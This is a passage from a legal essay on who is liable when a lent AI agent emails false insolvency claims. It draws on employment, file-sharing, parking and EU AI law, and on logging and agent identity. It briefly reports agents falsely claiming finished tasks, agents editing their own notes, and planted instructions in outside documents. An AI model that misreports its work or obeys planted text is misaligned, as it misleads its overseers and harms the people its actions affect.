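Some legal scholars want to change the law to close this gap. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares AI to an employee and argues that the human principal should be strictly liable for the harm the AI causes. Lior prefers this comparison to treating AI as a product, an animal or an electronic person. Huberman (2021) also defends vicarious liability, in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that using an AI agent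 in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

Ayres and Balkin's principle is attractive in Carla's case. A careful human debt collector would not tell strangers that a firm was insolvent without checking, and it's hard to see why Carla should be worse off because Ben used software. A court could compare the agent's emails with what a careful person would have sent, without deciding whether software can be careless.

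This comparison is harder to make when people do the work differently. An agent might check a million transactions overnight, make far fewer mistakes than a team of clerks, and still make one that no clerk would. If that mistake counts as negligence, the human behind the agent is close to being strictly liable. Lior would welcome this, but anyone who thinks people should pay only when they are at fault has reason to object.

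The comparison with employees also fails in other ways. An employee can lose his job for causing trouble and has at least some money to compensate a victim, but an agent has neither. An employer usually runs a business, can insure it, and can charge customers enough to cover the occasional accident, whereas Ana was doing a friend a favour.

When users share an agent, a court must also decide who "the principal" is before it can apply a rule that makes the principal pay. The lent-worker cases offer two methods. The court could look for the one person who controlled how the agent did the harmful act, as in *Mersey Docks*, or ask whether the agent was part of the work of two people at once, as Rix did in *Viasystems*. It would have to drop the requirement that the worker consent to a change of employer, because software can't consent. It could probably do so, since that requirement was meant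 to protect workers from having a new master imposed on them.

### Who controls how an agent does its work?

The *Mersey Docks* test works well for cranes because the person who chooses the cargo usually cannot control how the crane is operated. A user often can control how an agent works. When Ben told the agent to collect his overdue invoices, he set only the task, much as a crane's hirer chooses the cargo. In the same text box, he could also have told it to write only to the clients on his list, keep each message under fifty words, and show him every draft, which are all instructions about method.

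Ana also controlled the method, through her standing instructions and the approval setting. If the careless act was sending a damaging message without a human check, the obvious way to prevent it was the approval step, which only Ana could turn on. Ben could have asked the agent for drafts, though it might not have complied. An unused right to control the method still counts, so both had some control, and the situation looks more like *Viasystems* than *Mersey Docks*.

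The answer depends on what Ben and Ana each told the agent to do. If Ben had told it to contact everyone who did business with his debtors and warn them, he would have specifically directed the act that harmed Carla. In *Standard Oil*, the Court accepted that someone who hires a carriage and driver is responsible for harm he specifically directs, but not if he merely suggests a route. If Ana had instead given the agent a standing instruction to describe anyone who paid late as insolvent, Ben would be like a passenger whose driver was following an employer's order to ignore red lights.

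If the model invented the insolvency, neither of them had real control over the mistake, though Ana could have caught the message. The provider had no control over whom the agent wrote to that afternoon. Judges could ask whose job it was to prevent the error, but the crane cases give them little help, because in those cases the person who made the mistake could also have avoided it most easily.

The UK Supreme Court has moved away from asking whether an employer controls how people do their work. Many employees have skills that nobody else in the company could direct, so control now means that the employer can tell them what to do. By that standard, Ben controlled the agent. Most of the five reasons the court gave in 2012 for holding employers liable for harm done by their employees also apply to him.

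| Reason for holding an employer liable | Ana, who lent the agent | Ben, who gave it the task |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than the worker to have money or insurance | Yes, because the agent has neither | Yes, for the same reason |
| The work was on the employer's behalf | No | Yes |
| The work was part of the employer's business | No | Yes |
| The employer created the risk by assigning the work | Partly, by lending the agent with approvals switched off | Yes |
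| The employer had some control | Over settings and access | Over the task |

The court offered these as policy reasons and did not suggest that judges should simply count how many apply. Still, they favour holding Ben liable, whereas the German law on vehicle keepers favours holding Ana liable. The results differ because the two bodies of law have different purposes, one making keepers liable because they put a dangerous thing on the road and the other making employers liable because someone is doing their work.

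Payment could reverse the result. If Ana ran a debt-collection service and charged Ben for every invoice her agent recovered, the agent would be doing her business's work as well as Ben's. Ana would resemble Standard Oil, which charged for hoisting by the thousand and kept control of the winch. Ben would resemble Torrence, whose employee only gave signals with a whistle. The law on lent workers would then treat a paid lessor more severely than a friend, while the Graves Amendment treats a paid lessor of cars more leniently.

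## Who bears the doubt when nobody can prove who gave the instruction?

In the crane and winch cases, everyone knew who had been at the controls, but the victim of a shared agent may not. Suppose Ana had lent her bookkeeping agent to Ben and two other friends, and all four used her login. Carla's clients would have an email from the agent, and the provider's records might show only that someone using Ana's login had started the task. If all four denied starting it, a court could be sure that one of them was lying or mistaken and still have no reason to pick one over the others.

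### Having to prove, and having to explain

In an English or American civil case, the claimant normally bears the burden of proof, which means she has to show that her version of events is more likely than not. If the judge remains undecided, she loses. If the four users are equally likely to have given the instruction, Carla can show only a 25% chance that any one of them gave it, so she loses against all of them.

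A duty to produce evidence is milder, because a court can require a defendant to say what he knows without making him pay if the answer settles nothing. German courts call this a secondary burden to explain. It applies when the claimant cannot reasonably give details of what happened, while her opponent knows the essential facts and can reasonably be expected to share them, according to *Auswirkungen des aktuellen „Filesharing“-Urteils des EuGH auf das Telemediengesetz* (2018), a note by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament.

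Courts occasionally go further and reverse the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so the Supreme Court of California left it to each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. But both hunters had been careless. It would be much harder to justify making Ana's two other friends prove their innocence if they had only asked the agent to add up receipts.

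### Speeding drivers and unpaid parking

A speed camera may record a number plate but not the driver's face. Under section 172 of the United Kingdom's *Road Traffic Act 1988*, the police can require the vehicle's keeper to say who was driving. They can also require anyone else to give information that might identify the driver. A keeper who receives a written notice has 28 days to answer. Failing to answer is an offence unless he shows he didn't know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence.

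A keeper convicted of failing to name the driver gets six penalty points, according to *Failure to Provide Driver Information*, a guide by the solicitors Hodgkinsons. Minor speeding usually brings three, so a keeper who stays silent to avoid those points risks getting more. But the conviction is not for speeding, and it brings no compensation to anyone the car injured.

The defence is harder for companies to use because they must also show that they kept no record of who drove the vehicle and that this was reasonable. A firm with ten shared cars therefore has good reason to keep a list of drivers, while a family with one car does not need to.

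In England and Wales, *Recovery of unpaid parking charges* (Schedule 4 to the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*) lets a parking company claim an unpaid charge for parking on private land from the car's keeper if the company doesn't know both the driver's name and current address. The keeper can avoid this by supplying them. If she cannot tell which of her sons parked the car, she still has to pay, because there is no defence of reasonable diligence. She does not have to pay if the car was stolen, but a court will presume that it wasn't unless someone proves otherwise.

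The Schedule protects keepers in other ways. The parking company can recover no more than the amount in its notice. If it left no ticket on the car, the notice must reach the keeper within 14 days, while she still has a fair chance of remembering who had the keys.

A hire firm can pass the charge on if it sends the parking company three documents within 28 days: a signed statement that the car was on hire to a named person, a copy of the hire agreement, and a copy of the customer's signed acceptance of responsibility for parking charges. The parking company can then claim from the customer. The firm has to collect the customer's signature and address before handing over the keys. A business that leases out agents could do much the same when a customer first signs in, but friends rarely do any paperwork before a loan.

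### Who used the internet connection?

A shared internet connection is more like a shared agent than a car is. Several people can use it at once, and outsiders see only an IP address, the number that identifies the connection. Copyright owners who trace illegal file-sharing to that address find the subscriber, who may not have shared the files.

In the 2014 *BearShare* case, an internet subscriber's adult stepson had shared about 3,750 music files. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected a general duty to monitor or instruct adult relatives. A subscriber must do so only if he has concrete knowledge of a risk, for example from an earlier warning letter.

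In *Urheberrechtsverletzung über einen Internetanschluss* (2016), known as *Afterlife*, the BGH explained what an internet subscriber must disclose. If nobody else could use the connection, courts presume that the subscriber was the infringer. That presumption does not apply if he deliberately let others use the connection, but he must then say who had independent access and could have committed the infringement. He must also make reasonable enquiries and report what he learned. Saying that someone in the household could in theory have gone online is not enough.

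In *Afterlife*, a film company claimed 1,106 euros from a husband for allegedly sharing a *Resident Evil* film online. He named his wife as another user of the internet connection, and she testified that she hadn't shared the film. The trial judges found her no more believable than her husband, who also denied sharing it. The company could not prove its case against him, so it received nothing. The BGH upheld the result and said he did not have to keep records of his wife's internet use or search her computer.

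In the BGH's *Urheberrechtsverstoß durch Filesharing* (2017), a company argued that an internet subscriber should pay for the sharing of a computer game if he cannot prove that someone else shared it. The subscriber had questioned his wife and searched the household's computers without finding the game. His wife declined to testify, as spouses may. The BGH ruled against the company because its argument would have reversed the burden of proof. The court also did not hold it against the husband that he couldn't say what his wife had been doing at the time, since the warning letter had arrived almost two months later.

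Subscribers who know who shared a file but refuse to say do worse. TorrentFreak's *German Court* describes the *Loud* case, named after a Rihanna album. The parents knew which of their three children, who were adults according to DW, had shared the album but would not name the child, and a court ordered them to pay almost 3,900 euros. The BGH upheld the order in 2017, and the parents then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Constitutional complaint regarding disclosure of family internet usage in filesharing cases* (2019), the judges accepted that parents may stay silent to protect a child, but if they do, they risk a ruling against them.

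European law may require subscribers to say more than the BGH does. In *Bastei Lubbe* (2018), Michael Strotzer was sued over an audiobook. He said that his computer had been switched off and that his parents also had access to his connection, though to his knowledge they did not use file-sharing software. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a subscriber cannot escape liability just by naming a relative who might have had access, without details of when and how the relative used the connection. National courts must be able to obtain the evidence, or the copyright owner must have another effective remedy, such as a claim against the subscriber.

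The Deutscher Bundestag note concludes that *Afterlife* is consistent with this judgment. That seems generous, because the husband in *Afterlife* gave no details of when or how his wife went online.

American law gives the subscriber more protection. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced downloads to the internet connection of Thomas Gonzales, who ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors could go online. The company's lawyers questioned him, did not find out who was responsible, and sued him anyway. The Ninth Circuit held that even to begin a claim, the company needed some fact pointing to him beyond his being the subscriber. The court worried that, under the company's theory, anyone who shared a connection with a roommate would have to monitor it.

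| Rule | What the holder must disclose | If the holder stays silent | If the holder honestly cannot tell who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 172 (driving offences) | The driver's identity | He commits an offence | No offence if he was diligent; a company must also justify having no record |
| Schedule 4 (private parking) | The driver's name and address; a hire firm sends the hire documents | The keeper pays | The keeper pays |
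| German file-sharing cases | Who else had access and could have done it, and what he learned by asking | A court may treat him as the infringer | The copyright owner bears the loss |
| *Cobbler Nevada* | Nothing merely because he is the subscriber, though lawyers may be able to question him | The claim still needs other evidence | The copyright owner bears the loss |

### Which of these fits a shared agent?

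The four rules make more sense given what holders usually know and how much they could lose. A car has one driver at a time, its keeper usually knows who that was, and a parking charge is small. Making the keeper pay therefore does little harm in the occasional case where the keeper doesn't know who was driving. A household's internet connection has several users, and there is normally no useful record of what each did, so a similar rule would often make innocent subscribers pay.

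An agent can have as many users as an internet connection, but it can also keep much better records than a router or a car. This makes it more reasonable to require the owner to say who used it. However, the sums may be much larger than a parking charge. If Ana kept no records and had to pay 10,000 whenever she couldn't tell which friend was responsible, lending the agent would be a serious financial risk.

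A duty to explain suits the loan to three friends better. Ana would have to say who had access, ask them about Carla, check any records she could reach, and report what she found. If she knew it was Ben but wouldn't say so, she might have to pay for the loss herself, like the parents in *Loud*. If she honestly could not find out, Carla would bear the loss, unless Ana was liable for another reason, such as carelessness about the approval step.

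Both countries also give reasons to expect more from a business. Section 172 requires companies to justify missing records. In *Afterlife*, the film company pointed out that a freight forwarder who learns of damage the same day must investigate immediately. The BGH replied that commercial duties do not automatically apply to private people. On that reasoning, a firm that leases agents to a hundred customers should be able to say who gave an instruction, even if Ana doesn't have to.

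Under strict liability like the German vehicle keeper's, Carla could claim from Ana without identifying the user. Ana would then bear the doubt, because she would have to prove which friend gave the instruction before she could recover money from him. A rule about proof can also change how carefully people behave, since a borrower who expects to remain anonymous has less reason to fear liability.

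### What the log would have to show

For Carla's case, a court would want to know both who gave the instruction and who last changed the relevant settings. A useful log would therefore record:

- the account that started the task, with the time and the exact instruction;
- for a scheduled task, who created the schedule and who last changed it;
- the configuration in force, and who last changed each part of it and when;
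- each memory or outside document the agent read, who wrote it, and what it contained at the time;
- each message or payment, the credentials used, and whether anyone approved it.

The log should record the account by a permanent identifier rather than a display name, which anybody may be able to copy. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating the identity an agent sees as verified authority. The log should also include a copy of any outside document, because the document's author may edit it later, as happened with the planted rules in *Agents of Chaos*.

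In the original story, such a log might show that Ben started the task at 2:05 p.m. by asking for his overdue invoices to be collected, that Ana had turned off approvals in March, and that neither had mentioned insolvency. This would establish who did what, but not why the model wrote the false sentence. Evidence about the instruction settles much more when the instruction was harmful.

Carla would have none of these records. For a workspace agent, OpenAI and the company's administrators hold most of them. If Ana ran the agent on her own computer, she might have the only copy. The email provider knows which mailbox sent the message, but perhaps not who asked for it. The directive that the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on lets a court order a defendant to produce evidence he controls once the claimant has presented what she can reasonably obtain. But the directive covers intellectual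 property, so Carla would need a similar rule for her kind of claim.

Logs can also be incomplete or wrong. With a shared login, even a perfect record shows four people as one user. A provider may delete old entries before the victim learns of the harm, so she has reason to give notice quickly, and the owner has reason to save the records as soon as she does. OpenAI's logs for business customers cannot be altered, but an OpenClaw agent can edit its own daily notes. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. The agent's own account of who told it to write to Carla's clients would therefore be weak evidence.

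An owner who controls the machine can alter files too. One precaution is to add to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that if someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match. Ana could still recalculate all the codes, so someone else would need to keep a copy of a recent one.

### Number plates for agents

Carla also has to find Ana. A parking company can use a number plate to get the keeper's name from a government register. Agents generally have no number plates or register, so an email from a service account might give Carla only the name of a bot.

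In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the missing link "thin identity", a connection between each thing an AI does and a human principal. They compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. In their example, a householder lets an AI improve his internet connection, and months later the FBI asks why his network has been using a defence contractor's. Several companies' agents had worked on the job, some of which no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the change.

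Their solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. Each of its legally recognised actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to those owners. For a lent agent, the certificate would work like a number plate, letting Carla trace the agent to Ana but not to Ben.

Identifying Ben requires a record of who delegated the task. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed building on the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. An agent would carry credentials identifying itself and its user, and a signed statement of what the user had authorised it to do. If Ben had to sign such a statement before the agent worked for him, an email service could record that the agent was acting for Ben. If the agent used Ana's credentials for everybody, the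 signature would identify Ana, whoever had given the instruction.

The US standards agency, NIST, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. Srinivasan, a law student writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog in 2026, reports that a NIST concept paper discusses adapting existing identity management standards. Srinivasan complains that much of the technology for tracing agents is taking shape but no law requires anyone to use it.

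Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record each time one agent passes work to another. The record would name the agent that acted and its developer, and include the agent's instructions and outputs. This would help if Ana's agent had handed the invoices to another company's agent, but it would not distinguish between Ana and her three friends, because the record would not name the person who gave the original instruction.

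An identifier shows which account or digital key someone used, but that person may have been a thief. Number plates have the same limit. Ben should still be able to argue that his login was stolen, just as a car's keeper can prove that the car was.

### The privacy cost of keeping records

Recording everyone's instructions in case one of them causes harm is intrusive. Ben's requests reveal who owes him money, and a colleague might ask the same agent about an illness or a dispute with her manager. If Ana can read the whole record, her friends lose privacy by borrowing the agent.

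German and European courts take this kind of objection seriously. In *Afterlife*, the BGH doubted that private subscribers should generally have to record internet use, even after a warning letter. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the right to a private life protects everyone, not only the subscriber's relatives. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legal provisions on providing and obtaining information on subscriber data are unconstitutional* (2020) struck down rules on obtaining the data that telecommunications companies hold about their customers. But that case concerned general powers to obtain data, and a court order about one afternoon's emails would be much narrower.

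One reply is that many hosted agents already record this information, so a duty to disclose it need not mean collecting more. The main issue is then who can read the records and for how long. This argument is weaker for an agent on Ana's own computer, where a duty to keep logs might create records that would not otherwise exist.

The records could also keep users' identities separate from their instructions. Ana might see only which account used the agent and when, while the provider kept the instructions encrypted until a court ordered their release. Carla's lawyers would need to read the task that produced the emails, but not a colleague's questions about her health. The log would also protect the friends who only added up receipts, since it could show that they had nothing to do with Carla.

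How long to keep the records is harder to settle. Deleting them after a month would protect the agent's borrowers and might still give Carla enough time, since she would hear about the emails as soon as a client withdrew. But someone who was refused a loan because of an agent's false report might take a year to discover why. By then the records would be gone, and she would be as unsure who instructed the agent as if its users had shared a login.

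## What does current AI law already decide?

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations using what it calls high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest and does not cover ordinary bookkeeping, so it would not help Carla. Other AI laws also tend to miss her case, because lawmakers mostly had in mind the companies that make AI and the organisations that use it, not someone who lends an agent to a friend.

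### Providers and deployers

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines those roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. "Provider" therefore covers more than the company that supplies the model.

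These roles fit a lease well. A software company that leases out a recruitment agent under its own name is the provider, and the firm that uses the agent to hire staff is the deployer. The roles also fit a team channel, where employees use the agent under their company's authority and the company is the deployer.

The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer is hard to apply to a loan because the Act does not define "authority". *Recital 13*, an explanatory note to the Act, largely repeats the definition and adds that the use of a system may affect other people. Ana had authority over the agent she lent, and Ben had authority over the task. Ben is the more natural deployer because the definition depends on using the system. He was using the agent to collect business debts, and Ana was not using it then.

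Suppose Ben had borrowed the agent to collect money that friends owed him for a holiday. His use would be personal, so he would not be a deployer. Neither would Ana, who only lent the agent. Article 2(10) of the Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, separately exempts individuals from deployers' duties when their use is purely personal. The agent could still send a damaging email about a stranger, but nobody would have a deployer's duty to supervise it.

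Ana might be a provider if she had built the agent herself. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so on a literal reading, a hobbyist who builds an agent for her own accounts could be its provider. Lending it to a friend does not place it on the market, because that requires a commercial activity. Being a provider would matter little for a bookkeeping agent, since the Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems.

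### High-risk agents

Sorting job applicants and judging a person's creditworthiness are high-risk uses, but chasing invoices is not. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The deployer must also monitor the system, stop using it if it seems to present a serious enough risk, and report such risks and any serious incidents.

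A borrower may be unable to meet all these duties. Suppose Ben's firm borrows a hiring agent from Ana with permission only to chat with it. Ben can stop using it, but he can't restore an approval step that Ana removed or control the logs. Ana can do both, yet Article 26 requires nothing of her if she isn't using the agent. A careful lawyer would tell Ben not to borrow it unless Ana gave him enough control to meet his duties.

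Someone who alters an agent can also take over the provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens to anyone who:

- puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system so that it remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

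Someone who shares an agent is most likely to fall under the last of these without realising it. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If Ana rewrites her bookkeeping agent's standing instructions so that it ranks every CV Ben's firm receives, she has probably changed its purpose. If Ben once asks it to compare two CVs, that looks more like misuse. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 25, which may make the distinction clearer.

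The new provider takes on heavy duties, including a quality management system, technical documentation, a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and registration, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the current text. The original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must normally help the new provider with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. In that case, Ana could have all the duties and very little of the information she needs to meet them.

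None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 25 and 26. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system put on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

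Other parts of the Act are already in force. The definitions have applied since February 2025, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement and new transparency rules began on 2 August 2026. Under those rules, a provider whose system deals directly with people must design it so that those people know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. So Carla's clients might have learned that software wrote to them, but not that Ben had set it to work or that Ana had configured it.

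Carla could complain to a regulator that someone had broken the Act, but the Act would not entitle her to damages. A national court might treat a breach as evidence of carelessness. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, October 2026) notes that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has repeatedly said the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. Her claim is about preventing harm, and it leaves open who pays when harm occurs.

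### Software as a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable to compensate people for certain harm caused by defective products. It counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

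The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. An older agent could still come under the new rules if an update or its own continuous learning substantially modifies it. A victim also needs a national law that implements the directive, because a directive does not by itself create claims between private parties. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania have finished their laws and that twelve other countries, including Germany and Italy, have drafts. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

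Manufacturers used to have a strong defence if a fault arose after the product left their hands. The text published by the Council of the European Union removes that defence for software, updates and substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, which the company behind a hosted agent can do at any time. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is also liable for harm that behaviour causes.

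A borrower's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defective agent and Ben's clumsy instruction together destroyed a neighbour's family photographs, the neighbour could claim the whole loss from the manufacturer. The cap in Ana's contract would not reduce the claim, because the directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability by contract.

The directive also makes the victim's case easier to prove. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because she would have to explain how an AI system works internally, she need only show that a defect is likely. These rules help her against a manufacturer, but they don't help her find out which of an agent's four borrowers typed the instruction.

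Carla would still get nothing, because the directive excludes purely financial losses such as a lost contract. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October that customers who give an agent their bank logins would bear the resulting losses themselves. For agents that mostly send messages and move money, the directive's exclusion of financial losses may matter more than all of its rules on software.

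### When does reconfiguring an agent make someone its manufacturer?

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may say which modifications are substantial. If they don't, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

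Switching off an approval step raises the risk, but Ana used a setting that her provider offered. The provider presumably foresaw that customers would use it, and arguably authorised the change, which would keep the modification within the provider's control. Ana is also protected because she lent the agent to her friend Ben as a favour, which is not commercial supply. Free supply can still be commercial in other cases, for example as part of a promotion.

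Suppose instead that a business connects its own tool for controlling greenhouse heating to a bookkeeping agent and leases the result to growers. If the agent overheats a greenhouse and injures someone, the business may well be liable as a manufacturer. The original agent's maker could argue that it never agreed to the change, since making a connection technically possible does not alone count as consent. The business could avoid liability only by proving that the harm came from a part it had not affected, such as the underlying model. That may be very hard to prove when the model was acting on the business's instructions.

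Configuration is also hard to classify because much of it is ordinary prose. The directive does not treat information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product. If a colleague sells Ben a page of instructions to paste into his own agent, she could argue that she sold him only information. A court might reply that the text determines what the software does. Her argument is much weaker if she supplies the complete agent with its tools connected.

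A business that leases out an agent unchanged may still be liable for harm the agent causes. It would probably count as a distributor, since it supplies the product for use in the course of trade. A victim who cannot identify a responsible company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. If the distributor does neither within a month, it becomes liable itself. British hire firms can avoid liability for parking charges in a similar way, though they name the customer rather than a supplier.

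The directive also does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so if volunteers wrote the program that runs Ana's agent, a victim could not claim from them. The victim could try to claim from the company that sells access to the model, but would have to show that the model itself was defective.

### Frontend and backend operators

European institutions once considered rules that dealt directly with divided control. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission proposed strict liability for operators of some risky technologies used in public. It distinguished the frontend operator, who mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, from the backend operator, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. Under the proposal, whichever operator had more control over the risk would be strictly liable.

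The European Parliament adopted the same distinction in a draft regulation included in its resolution of October 2020. Operators of listed high-risk systems would have been strictly liable and would have needed insurance. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they were not at fault, for instance by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and kept it updated. If a system had several operators, they would have been jointly and severally liable, and would then have divided the cost according to how much control each had.

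Ben resembles a frontend operator, because he decided to use the agent and stood to benefit. The provider resembles a backend operator. Ana is harder to classify because she defined some of the agent's features and could change them at any time, but supplied neither the model nor the service it ran on. She might have been a minor backend operator, or a frontend operator who did not benefit from that task. If both she and Ben counted as operators, Carla could have claimed from either under the draft, and each would have had to prove that they had been careful, which would have been hard for Ana because she would have had to explain the missing approval step.

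The draft would also have required the operator to compensate the victim if a third party tampered with a system and could not be traced or had no money. An operator could not have escaped liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

In 2022 the Commission instead proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive, which would have kept national fault rules but made it easier to link fault to harm. If a victim proved that someone had breached a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI did, courts would in some circumstances have presumed that it had. People using AI privately would have faced this presumption only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. Carla could have argued that turning off approvals was material interference.

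The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new law that would make AI companies liable for harm in the same way as other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Neither side seems to have considered people who lend agents. A new law aimed only at AI companies might help Carla recover her money from the provider, but it would not determine what Ana and Ben owe each other.

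### "The AI did it" in California

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This could apply to the provider, who developed the shared agent, to Ben, who used it, and to Ana, who arguably modified it when she changed its settings.

The law does not make any of them liable. Carla would still have to prove a claim, such as negligence. The law preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Ben could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but he could argue that he had no reason to expect it to write to a stranger's clients. In practice these arguments may sound very similar, and judges will have to distinguish between them.

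AB 316 also does not rank the defendants by responsibility. Ana can blame Ben's instruction, Ben can blame Ana's settings, and both can blame the provider. The law does keep responsibility among people and companies, which gives a victim some help when all three defendants would prefer to blame the software.

### An airline's chatbot and a recruiter's software

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650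 Canadian dollars in damages.

The Air Canada case is good authority against blaming the software, but it helps very little in deciding whether Ana or Ben is responsible. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own site to serve its own customers, so the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between an owner and a borrower. Moffatt was also a customer who relied on what the company told its customers, whereas the false statement about Carla went to other people. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

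In *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco, Derek Mobley sued the supplier of recruitment software rather than the employers that used it. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs with those employers and was rejected every time. He alleged that Workday's screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only supplied software.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main discrimination claims against Workday to proceed. American employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, in the legal sense. The judge held that Workday could be such an agent if employers had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025, she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

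This means the seller of a leased AI agent may be directly liable when its customers hand over a decision that the law regulates, though the customers remain liable too. But the reasoning depends on statutes that expressly mention agents. It would not easily apply to a loan like Ana's, because she did not agree to make decisions for Ben and no discrimination law was involved.

### English law without a new statute

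England has no general statute on liability for AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on AI harms for consultation in January 2026. The draft starts from the premise that an AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. Victims must rely on ordinary law, mainly negligence. The group's statements do not bind judges, but English courts have cited its earlier work with approval.

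On this view, a judge would ask whether Ana, Ben or the provider had been careless. Defamation might be a better claim for Carla than negligence, because English law is reluctant to compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness. A person who publishes a damaging falsehood can be liable without having been careless. But Carla would have to show that Ana or Ben published an email that neither of them wrote or saw, and it is unclear which of them, if either, a court would treat as the publisher.

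| Instrument | Provider | Owner who lends | Borrower or lessee | Could Carla recover her 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only if she uses the agent professionally or counts as a provider | Yes, if the use is professional | No, it creates no right to damages |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, as manufacturer | Only if she supplies it commercially | No | No, it excludes financial loss alone |
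| Parliament's 2020 draft (never law) | Yes, as backend operator, unless product liability law covers it | Probably, as an operator | Yes, if he has some control and benefits | Possibly |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Yes, if at fault | Yes, if at fault | Yes, if at fault | Only if national law covers her loss |
| California's AB 316 | Yes | Yes, if she modified or used it | Yes | Only through another claim |
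| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Not considered | Yes, when a company runs a chatbot for its own customers | Not considered | No, she did not rely on the statement |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Possibly, if employers delegate hiring decisions to it | Not considered | An employer stays liable under existing law | No, it concerns discrimination |
| UK draft statement | Yes, if careless | Yes, if careless | Yes, if careless | Uncertain; defamation may be her best claim |

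## Which liability rule gives both owner and borrower a reason to take care?

Existing law leaves so much unsettled between Ana and Ben that a court or legislature could choose a default rule based on its effects. Economists who study accidents judge a rule by how much harm it prevents and what that prevention costs. A rule that always makes the same person pay does poorly by this standard when two people could each have made the harm less likely.

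### The cheapest person to prevent the harm

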